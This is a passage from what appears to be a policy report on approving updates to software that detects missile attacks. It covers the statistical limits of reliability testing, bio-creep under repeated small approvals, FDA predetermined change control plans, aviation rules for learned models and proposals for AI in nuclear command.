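For misses, the rule of three uses the number of attacks instead of a length of time. If a system detects all of n attacks, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. A claim that a system misses fewer than 1 percent of attacks needs about 300 attacks, all detected, and a claim of fewer than 0.1 percent needs about 3,000. No attacks are available to count, so the upper bound is 100 percent.

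Launches are the nearest substitute. Borja reports 200 a year, so the center could test a detector on 300 in 18 months. It would need other sensors to identify any launch the detector missed, and the result would apply only to peacetime launches.

Engineers can simulate 3,000 attacks, but the resulting claim covers only attacks like the simulated ones. To be cautious about assuming that real attacks will be similar, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating the system as failing whenever such an assumption is false. Suppose analysts see a 10 percent chance that a real attack would differ from the simulations in some way that matters. Even if the detector misses only 0.1 percent of simulated attacks, the overall chance of a miss is then taken to be 0.9 × 0.1 percent plus 10 percent, or about 10.1 percent. Making the simulations more realistic might lower that figure, but running another million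 of them would barely change it.

### Why testing alone falls short

In the early 1990s two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not establish the failure rates that governments and industry were demanding of critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait over a million years for a single copy to fail, and 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies tested at once.

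They also considered feeding inputs to the system faster than it would receive them in use. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they would finish all the tests in 16 days. But systems that receive inputs slowly usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to judge whether every answer is right.

Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear first and each later repair improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair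 can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so the evidence has to start accumulating again after every change.

Engineers might build a system that fails once in a billion hours, but they would not know that it was this reliable until it had been in use for a very long time.

One false attack warning a century is about one per million hours, a thousand times less strict than the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testers still can't demonstrate that rate, mainly because a country has one warning system rather than a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, although others often said they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers are able to collect.

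When a board decides what a warning may trigger, it has to assume some rate of false warnings. Reviewers should certainly check for good practice, but those checks don't show whether to expect a false warning every five years or every five hundred. The board therefore also needs an estimate of the failure probability, though some engineers consider such estimates useless for software and would rely on checks for good practice instead.

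### What a new version can inherit

If operating experience must be counted from zero after every change, a warning center that updates its software each year can never support a claim of fewer than three false warnings a year. Engineers therefore argue that the old version ran well for years and the new one is at least as good. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much confidence that argument justifies.

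The method uses Bayesian inference, which starts with beliefs expressed as probabilities and revises them as test results arrive. Assessors normally have to give a probability for every possible failure rate of both versions, which few could justify. Here they need to state only two beliefs, one about the old version and one comparing it with the new. The method then reports the most pessimistic result that any set of beliefs consistent with those two statements would give. It assumes that both versions do the same job in the same conditions, that the tests are independent and representative of real use, and that the new version passes all of them.

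In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old version fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the 1 percent and 10 percent doubts do not overlap, so both statements are true with a probability of only 89 percent. The worst case also assumes that the new version fails on 1 demand in 1,000 if both statements are true, and on every demand otherwise. Its average probability of failure per demand is then 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.111.

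| Tests passed without failure | Worst-case expected probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 |

A few tests are enough to rule out a version that always fails, so the figure drops quickly. But it never goes below 0.001, because the assessor has not ruled out that both versions fail at exactly that rate. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs stronger evidence about the old version.

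For false warnings, a center could treat each day as a demand. A thousand days without a false warning, a little under three years, would then support an expected rate of about one every two and a half years. For missed attacks there are no tests to pass, so the figure stays at 11 percent, and even that requires more confidence in the old version than anyone could justify.

Littlewood and colleagues show that taking the old version's record as the starting belief about the new one, then adding the new test results, is too optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In one of their examples, after 100,000 tests without a failure, this method gives about 9 failures per million demands, while the cautious figure is about 26.

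They chose their numbers for illustration and knew of no case in which anyone had quantified their confidence that a changed system was "no worse" than the old one. Confidence of 90 percent is easier to justify after correcting one line of code than after retraining a detector.

A supplier may also point to its record of successful updates. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful updates, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will fail.

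Experience under different conditions is even weaker evidence. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new conditions would be no more demanding. A detector that has worked well over one ocean could likewise perform poorly over another.

### Many small approvals

A board that regularly approves changes must also consider how its mistakes accumulate. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of passing each bad update. If it receives twenty bad updates and judges each independently, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. If only five of the twenty are bad, the chance is 23 percent.

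Losses in detection can build up even if the board applies its own rules correctly. If it compares each update only with the version before it and accepts any that lowers the detection rate by no more than one point, ten updates can take the rate from 95 to 85 percent.

Drug regulators know this problem from trials that test only whether a new drug is not much worse than the current one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call it bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, they studied it by simulating diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identified, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. They compared several approval policies,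 running each simulation 50 times.

In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable on its own, but any two in a row made both measures worse. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end.

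| Approval policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the first version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest approved version only | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing updates only with the latest version allowed the slow decline. Using only the first version as the baseline prevented that but gave up later gains, because a poor update could still beat a weak original. Only the last policy did well in both simulations.

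The policy's error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the 15-round window. Spread evenly, the budget allows about a 1.3 percent chance of error per update instead of 5 percent. The policy also tests each version only on data collected after its maker proposed it, so the maker can't have tuned the version to the test.

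The budgeted policy slows improvement. When every proposal was four points better than the approved version, it reached about the same final accuracy as the other policies but took longer. Feng and colleagues also found that no budget can control errors indefinitely without blocking too many good updates, and suggested a full expert review every couple of years.

These results assume that patients stay much the same over time. In a simulation where the versions' relative performance kept changing, the budgeted policy ended with a sensitivity of 63 percent, compared with 77 percent for keeping the first version. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval rules that work when the data shift. Attack warning has this problem too, since other countries keep changing their missiles.

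A warning center has less data than the simulations, which mostly supplied 200 or more new patients each round. With 200 launches a year, a one-point drop in detection means two more missed launches, a change that chance could easily hide. The center can still adopt the easiest remedy, which is to keep every approved version in working order and compare each candidate with all of them.

### Evidence that doesn't come from testing

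Mathematical proof can settle narrow questions completely. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of proving that a program produces a certain output only if two of its modules agree. For attack warning, engineers might prove that the software never sends an alert order on one sensor's report alone. If the proof covers the code around a learned model and doesn't depend on the weights, then unlike a test record, it still holds after every retraining.

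The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that any claim of dependability should state exactly which properties it covers. This matters for proofs because they apply to a description of the system. A proof about the alert order would not rule out a chip altering the message afterwards. Nobody could prove that a detector recognizes every missile either, because nobody can define what every missile looks like in sensor readings.

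Requiring separate channels to agree can greatly reduce false alarms, but it is hard to show by how much. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

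Independence is also nearly impossible to confirm. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million. They fail together about 1,000 times as often as independent versions would, yet a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Two learned detectors trained on the same archive are particularly likely to share mistakes. A radar and an infrared satellite with separate processing are a better pair, because physics as well as test results supports their independence.

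The most useful step may be to reduce the evidence needed. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extreme software reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could not assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

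In the same way, a warning center could limit a new detector to calling a conference of duty officers. One false alarm a month might be tolerable for that, and three months without a false alarm are enough to support the claim that the rate is no higher. If the detector could order bomber crews to start their engines, the center might want fewer than one false alarm a decade, and supporting that claim takes 30 years without one. The center could also let the new detector add alarms but not cancel those of the old version or of other sensors. This produces extra false alarms, but the center then doesn't need to show that the new detector misses nothing the old one would have caught.

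Small approvals can also erode the limits on a detector's authority. After a good year, someone may propose that the detector also alert a second command post, and a year later that it start a checklist automatically. The board should compare each request with the authority it originally granted and ask for the evidence that the new consequence requires.

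## Approving retraining in advance: the medical device plan

A change board that reviews a retrained detector every year will often judge the same kind of change with the same tests. US medical device law lets a regulator do much of this review once, in advance. A company can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application to sell a device. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make later and the tests each one must pass. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application.

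### Why the ordinary rules discourage updates

The FDA authorizes devices by three main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. Many others go through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

After a 510(k) clearance, the maker needs a new submission for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device. The rule for devices with premarket approval is stricter and covers most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all. Engineers retrain a detector to change its performance, so retraining will usually need a submission. A maker with a small improvement has to decide whether it justifies the cost and the wait, and may hold it back until there are enough improvements to file together.

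Congress changed this in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that would otherwise need a submission doesn't need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA can attach conditions, such as performance requirements or a duty to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

The FDA proposed such plans in 2019, published draft guidance in April 2023, and issued the final text in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the main difference from the draft is that the final text covers all AI, not only machine learning. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still asks for the same three parts. That version was still current in September 2026, when the insurer Medmarc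 noted in *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* that the companion guidance for devices without AI was still a draft.

The guidance isn't binding, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorized a plan, the maker has to follow it.

### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For each change, the maker states whether people or software will install it, whether every device will get the same version or each hospital will get its own, and roughly how often updates will come. The FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate three kinds of change, each with some similar changes that would need a new submission.

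| Kind of change | Allowed under the example plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Retraining an intensive-care alarm to give fewer false alarms | Claiming that the alarm now predicts a crisis before it begins |
| Inputs | Running skin-lesion software on more phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Using images from a thermal camera |
| Use | Retraining ventilator software for a group of patients on whom data used to be scarce | Judging the retrained version against a different reference standard from the planned one |

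The intensive-care example shows how exact the description has to be. The retrained alarm must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a stated margin of the original device's. Retraining also happens to make the model able to predict a crisis. The maker can't advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A plan also can't change a device's intended use.

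The second part is the modification protocol, which gives the method for each change in four steps.

In the first step, data management, the maker explains how it will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. Test data should generally come from several hospitals that did not supply the training data. The FDA also asks how the maker will stop developers from gradually learning the test set through repeated use, and how it will detect tampering with the data.

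The retraining step covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a fixed date, or signs that patients no longer resemble those in the training data. For evaluation, the maker sets the measures, statistical tests and passing scores in advance. It has to compare each new version with the original device and with the version it would replace. This guards against bio-creep, the slow decline in performance that a series of small approvals can allow. The last step, update procedures, covers installation, notice to users, monitoring and, where applicable, a plan for returning to the previous version.

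The third part is the impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the original device, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. Two changes can each be acceptable alone and still conflict. For example, one retraining might teach the intensive-care alarm to ignore very brief signals, and a later change might add a sensor that sends only brief signals. The alarm might then ignore the new sensor.

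### Failed updates and departures from the plan

If a new version misses its passing scores, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted file would be a fair reason, but the maker makes that judgment itself.

A maker can also depart from the method in its plan. In the ventilator example, the company retrained its model for the planned group of patients but had to use a different standard for deciding which answers were right. It would need a new submission even though the change itself was on the list. Departing from a plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize devices or seek an injunction. Revising the plan normally requires a submission too. A maker can always choose not to make a planned change.

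Users should learn from the device's labeling that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labeling should describe what changed, what data the maker used and how well the device now performs. It should not mention changes that aren't in the user's version. The FDA asks makers whether users will be able to read the new labeling before installing an update, or to decline the update, but doesn't require either.

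The plan stays fixed, although the model it covers could in principle keep changing. The FDA will consider plans that let software install its own updates as it learns, and suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go. It regards these devices as more complex and recommends that makers discuss them with its reviewers early. A 2025 journal article, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, argues that one-time approval is inadequate because machine-learning models "evolve as they are exposed to new data". Only models that learn in service change this way. For a frozen model, a plan permits a series of separate, tested releases.

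### One update made under a plan

The clearest public example is Fibresolve, software that examines chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that doctors find hard to distinguish from about 200 related diseases. The FDA authorized version 1, along with a plan, in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues evaluated version 2 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

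The company made one planned change. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. If those extra data are missing, the software uses version 1.

The test set had 300 patients from two US centers, 83 of them with IPF. None of the 300 had been in the training data. The results had to show statistically that version 2 met the targets set for the original device, recognizing more than 30 percent of patients with IPF and clearing more than 80 percent of the others. They also had to show that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure. The last column of the table converts the two fixed targets into numbers of patients, assuming the usual 5 percent significance level.

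| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fewest needed to meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF recognized, of 83 | 34 | 37 | 33 |
| Other patients correctly cleared, of 217 | 188 | 191 | 184 |

Version 2 passed. If it had recognized only 32 of the 83, the company could not have released it. The target was this strict only because version 1 had exceeded it by one patient.

The 10-point margin was much looser. On its own, it would probably have let through an update that found no new patients with IPF and missed four of those version 1 recognized, or about one in eight. The company based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which ran from 31 to 52 percent. This is a poor way to set a limit, because a smaller original test would have given a wider interval and so allowed a larger loss.

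The two versions gave different results for ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones, apparently one missed case of IPF and one false positive. The rate of negative flips was low, but the improvement was also small and could be due to chance. On the 137 thin-slice scans, the type Fibresolve normally works with, version 2 detected one more case of IPF and produced two fewer false positives. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions detected only about 12 percent of IPF cases.

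The company had also tested version 1 on these 300 patients, whose records date from 2005 to 2018. Reusing them makes comparing the versions efficient because the cases are identical. But it provides no new evidence about how either version performs on today's patients and scanners, and the test set will become less useful if the company also uses it for versions 3 and 4.

### How widely makers use the plans

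Most machine-learning medical devices are still authorized without a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, or about 17 percent. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anesthesiology. The makers came from nine countries, and US companies had 17 of the plans. An undated trade report, Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review*, describes a marked rise in plans in 2024 but suggests that many companies may wait to see how others fare.

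Counting plans doesn't show which changes they allow or how often makers use them. An update made under a plan needs no submission, so it doesn't appear in the FDA's list of authorizations. The agency gets a summary of past updates if the maker later files for something outside the plan, but even then it does not intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. Published evaluations like Fibresolve's are therefore valuable, but they probably give too favorable a picture, because a company has more reason to publish a success than an update it had to abandon.

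### Similar rules elsewhere

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator issued shared principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021 and five principles for change plans in 2023. Under the 2023 principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence and transparent, and should cover the product's whole life. These principles are broad enough to fit different national laws, and they contain no passing scores. In 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a larger group of regulators, completed its own document on change plans for software of all kinds. Medmarc reports that the document assumes a device's intended use will stay the same. It also reports that Australia has drafted guidance.

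The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also allows some changes to be approved in advance. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation, which must also explain how the system will continue to comply. The Act covers many kinds of product besides medical devices and specifies the protocol in less detail than the FDA does, so more depends on what each assessor accepts. It also explicitly covers continuous learning, whereas the FDA considers such systems case by case.

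### Objections and replies

The public can see little of what a plan permits. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the planned changes, the tests and the performance each change must reach, but makers can leave out trade secrets. Summaries of AI devices often lack detail. Of the 168 devices authorized in 2024, only 77 had summaries that reported the sex or the race and ethnicity of the patients studied. Without this information, a hospital can't tell whether the test patients resembled its own. The case for withholding a passing score is weak, because the score reveals very little about how a model works. Companies do have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues keep Fibresolve's full architecture and training procedure private.

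A more serious concern is that the maker tests the new version, decides whether it has passed and releases it. The FDA has reviewed the method but sees no results before patients are exposed to the update. The agency answers that makers must keep records under a federally regulated quality system and that departing from a plan is illegal. These requirements deter cheating but do less to prevent honest mistakes. If the test set no longer resembles current patients, for example, the maker could follow the plan perfectly and still release a worse device.

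Monitoring after release should catch such mistakes. The FDA "anticipates" that makers will monitor their devices, and asks any maker without a monitoring plan to explain why it doesn't need one. Draft guidance from January 2025 goes further by discussing monitoring for data drift, a change in the data a device receives, as *From Bench to Bedside* describes. The FDA had not finalized that draft by October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that doing so was among the agency's priorities for the coming year. That August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

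Supporters reply that doing without these plans is also harmful. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without plans, reviews could become a bottleneck that keeps improvements from patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that under the old system an improvement could take years to reach the clinic, and that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision. The argument is good when an update brings a large benefit. Fibresolve's update recognized only three more patients out of 83, possibly by chance, so waiting for a test on new patients would have done little harm.

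## Why the medical plan fits attack warning poorly

When the FDA approves a change plan, the maker can update its device by the approved method for years without FDA review of each new version. That is reasonable if the maker can test every version on real patients and later find out whether its answers were right. An attack-warning center could write a plan with the same headings but would have trouble filling in most of them.

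### What a medical plan takes for granted

The makers of Fibresolve tested their update on 83 patients who had the disease. Warning centers have only test launches to use. The Missile Defense Agency used two Minuteman tests in 2025 to collect data and exercise its communication links, according to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System*, a 2026 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office. Missiles in an attack also can't be counted as separate cases the way patients can. An attack by a hundred missiles is closer to one case, because whatever makes the detector miss the first missile may make it miss the rest.

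Shorter-range missiles are an exception. Iran and the Houthis have fired many at Israel while American radars tracked them, and DOT&E calls the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of such events "highly valuable" for improving software and tests. A detector for regional attacks can therefore be trained on real cases, and a medical-style plan would suit it better than it would suit a detector for longer-range attacks.

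The maker of a medical device can often check the device's answers later, when a biopsy comes back or the patient gets worse. Warning centers can do the same for regional launches. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. For regional warning, the instruction counts a report of an event that never happened as a false report and a missed missile as a mission failure. Staff can keep this score as long as regional launches continue, but a nuclear attack on the United States would be confirmed by the explosions.

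Patients change slowly, and not in response to the software. A country that wants its missiles to get through can redesign them to avoid detection and choose which features to reveal in tests. DOT&E has reported since fiscal year 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops the targets and computer models that represent them.

Medical plans also rely on harm appearing gradually enough for someone to stop it. Suppose an update makes a hospital detector miss an extra 2 percent of cases. If hospitals use it on 1,000 patients with the disease each month, it will miss 20 more of them a month, so a maker that follows up its results could notice and withdraw the update. If an update does the same to a missile detector, there are no missed attacks to count. At one attack per century, the fault could stay hidden for decades, and the first evidence of it might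 be the attack itself. Extra false alarms are easier to notice, because each one brings officers into a conference, but withdrawing the update would be too late if a false warning had already led to a launch.

### Who judges the operator

The FDA neither makes nor uses the devices it authorizes, whereas Strategic Command relied on the warnings from the system it oversaw and directed the nuclear forces that might respond to them. Under the 2011 instruction, the command certified the data from the warning satellites, and its missile-warning office controlled the system's design and procedures through configuration control boards. Later rules may have replaced this arrangement, although an Air Force unit still cited the instruction in 2017.

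In autumn 2012, for example, the Air Force's test center spent two weeks testing a new infrared satellite and its ground software on real and simulated launches. DOT&E reported that Strategic Command would use the results for its own certification. The testers found a deficiency, and the Air Force held another trial, fixed the problem and accepted the system in May 2013. Strategic Command certified it that August. In its report for 2013, DOT&E judged the system effective but found that the Air Force had satisfactorily dealt with only one of nine earlier recommendations. One that remained open was to verify that new procedures had resolved "configuration-related reliability concerns".

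DOT&E is an outside check with some influence, but it mostly approves test plans and reports its findings, whereas the FDA can keep a device off the market. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan because the plan lacked resources for flight tests. Testing continued despite the rejection, although the agency later got money for a test ship, which removed one of the main objections.

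The most relevant recent case is the upgrade to Advanced Object Classification, the software that sorts objects for the early-warning radars. The Space Force installed it at the radar in Clear, Alaska, then tested it there in April and May 2025 using modeling and simulation. DOT&E had approved the test plan but did not observe the test.

This check has become weaker. DOT&E said in its annual report that testers lacked the tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). The office has since lost more than half its staff and cut the number of programs it oversees from 251 to 152, according to the watchdog group POGO.

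There is a good case for self-certification, because the command that depends on the warnings wants them to be right and knows the system better than most outsiders. But the command must also keep the system running and bring in upgrades on time, and both duties put pressure on whoever must decide that a new version has failed.

Secrecy makes it even harder for outsiders to judge a plan. A public summary of the kind the FDA recommends would show an adversary which missiles a warning detector handles badly, so the military has good reason not to publish one. A second team with clearance could still review a secret plan. The military's reason for secrecy also doesn't apply to unclassified reports, yet on July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. POGO found in mid-August that the reports were still online.

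### The same test for two detectors

Suppose a company plans to retrain software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might contain this sentence, with invented numbers:

> The test uses 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 700 without, all checked by CT scan and taken in the past year at three hospitals that supplied no training data. The retrained version must detect at least 279 of the 300, wrongly flag no more than 35 of the 700, and miss no more than three cases that the current version detects.

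Finding 279 of 300 collapsed lungs is just enough to show, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that the software's detection rate is above 90 percent. A reviewer can dispute any of these numbers, but the company can obtain them all.

The same sentence for a missile detector has gaps:

> The test uses ___ attacks and ___ years of ordinary recordings, all checked by ___ and all from countries that supplied no training data. The retrained version must detect at least ___ of the attacks, give no more than ___ false warnings, and miss no more than ___ attacks that the current version detects.

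| Quantity | X-ray detector | Missile detector |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 collapsed lungs | No attacks; about 200 launches a year as substitutes |
| Confirmation | CT scan | A second sensor for a launch; the impact for an attack |
| Test cases from a new source | Three other hospitals | One country's launches, withheld from training |
| Harmless cases wrongly flagged | At most 35 of 700 | Countable in complete recordings |
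| Detections lost in retraining | At most three | Countable for launches only |

If engineers leave simulated attacks aside and use only what they can measure, the sentence becomes much narrower:

> The retrained version must detect every launch that the current version detects among the 300 most recent confirmed launches, none of which were used in training. It must also give no attack warning in ten years of complete recordings.

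This is a good test, and a change board should reject a version that fails it, but passing is weaker evidence. By the rule of three, ten years without a false warning rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every three years. Missed detections are measured on peacetime launches, and allowing for statistical error does not show how often the version would miss an attack.

### Changes that a plan could cover

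Advance approval is still useful for changes whose effects engineers can calculate beforehand, such as replacing a sensor. A new sensor gives slightly different counts for the same heat, so technicians have to adjust the calibration table. A plan could let them do so without a board meeting, as long as the new sensor's brightness readings then agree with the old one's to within 1 percent. In the invented two-weight detector, which raises an alarm at a score of 0.85, each unit of brightness adds 0.01, so engineers can calculate how much any remaining difference would change the score.

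For a spot with a brightness of 80, a 1 percent error changes the score by 0.008. Only events that score within about 0.01 of the threshold can gain or lose an alarm, and engineers can list every such event in the archive before anyone works on the equipment. If the list includes a launch, the board can tighten the limit.

The plan could also allow engineers to suppress alarms from a known natural or industrial source that keeps causing them, such as a volcano or a gas flare. Each suppression would have an end date and limits on area and brightness. Before it takes effect, engineers would add the heat of a recorded launch to images of the source and confirm that the detector still raises an alarm. The suppression of the altitude alarm at Guam had no such limits.

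Retraining doesn't belong on this list, because engineers can't calculate its effects beforehand. A plan could still set the procedure in advance, including which data engineers may add, which recordings they must withhold and what scores the new version needs. The board would still decide whether to install it. This gives up the main attraction of a medical plan, release without another review, but keeps one of its best features, which is that people agree on the passing scores before they know which candidate would benefit.

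A written plan may also be better than decisions made under pressure. In response to real attacks, the Missile Defense Agency has been updating the software of THAAD, a system that shoots down shorter-range missiles. DOT&E said that these updates "should undergo appropriate operational testing". A plan written in peacetime could have named the tests that even an urgent update had to pass.

Attack warning already has written rules for changes, so a plan would have something to build on. The 21st Space Wing's *Operations Maintenance Scheduling* (2017), an instruction for units that ran warning radars, refers to separate NORAD and Strategic Command rules on "change control management and test control". Outside agencies had to send a worksheet listing procedures, personnel and equipment at least six weeks before the main categories of test, and the radar site could not take part without one.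 One squadron could play a tape of a simulated mass raid every other Wednesday to check its system. The instruction governs when a test may happen and who must agree to it, and a retraining plan would add requirements for what the new version has to achieve.

### How aviation treats a learned model

Civil aviation has so far concentrated on learned models that engineers train on the ground and freeze before they enter service. Its ordinary certification rules are simpler than an FDA plan. Any change to an approved aircraft design needs its own approval, and a change is major if it appreciably affects reliability or how the aircraft operates. Useful retraining would often be a major change, so the new weights would go back for approval, whereas under an FDA plan the maker could release them itself.

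The detailed rules for learned models are unfinished. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union's aviation safety regulator (EASA), covers software that assists people or works in a team with them. A warning detector that reports to duty officers would have much the same role. The document describes its objectives as a first set, not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA then proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in a notice responding to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

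Industry is writing a matching standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE (2025), the European standards body, released a draft for comment in August 2025, and the joint committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, according to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). Harder cases will take longer, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists mid-2027 as the due date for a draft study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

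Aviation's rule suits attack warning because it doesn't depend on having attacks to test against. A board can freeze a model and require new approval for every new version even if it knows little about how the model would perform in a war.

The rest of aviation's method transfers less well to attack warning. EASA's guidance uses an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a model is supposed to work. For a camera that helps a pilot land, engineers can list the runways, the weather and the light. For a missile detector, the list would have to include missiles that nobody outside the enemy's government has seen. Aviation also has an outside regulator and a growing body of evidence from thousands of aircraft.

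### Published proposals for nuclear systems

Published work on AI in nuclear command has focused mostly on where to allow it, and less on what should happen when someone changes a model already in use. That question may already be practical. Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing, and that more would be added in small steps. They may have counted hand-written rules as AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence that learned detectors are in use than a named system would be.

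The most direct treatment of retraining, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), covers defense software in general. It compares the Pentagon's software-buying rules with what an AI system needs over its life, and rates their coverage of retraining as partial because they contain no clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining a model or authorizing it again. It warns of "procedural flattening", in which a program team treats a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. Of the policies it examines, a White House budget office memorandum on buying AI comes closest to filling the gap. The memorandum supports contracts that require continued monitoring, test data under the agency's control, and performance standards that each new version must meet before deployment. However, it exempts national security systems, which include attack warning.

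Nuclear forces already have a rule requiring repeated testing, but it applies to weapons. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes a 2020 instruction that requires the armed services to test enough each year to detect a set loss of reliability or accuracy since the year before. The instruction also distinguishes yearly from lifetime degradation, which matters because small losses can add up. The limits are redacted. Hayes notes that modern command systems will need measures of their AI algorithms' reliability, which the instruction doesn't provide, and that any newer rules for assessing those algorithms remain opaque.

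*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the same problem, giving drift under real conditions as one reason to ban AI from launch decisions altogether. For military AI more widely, it recommends international validation protocols and a permanent standards body that can revise its rules as systems change. The ban would not settle how to govern a detector that only gives warning.

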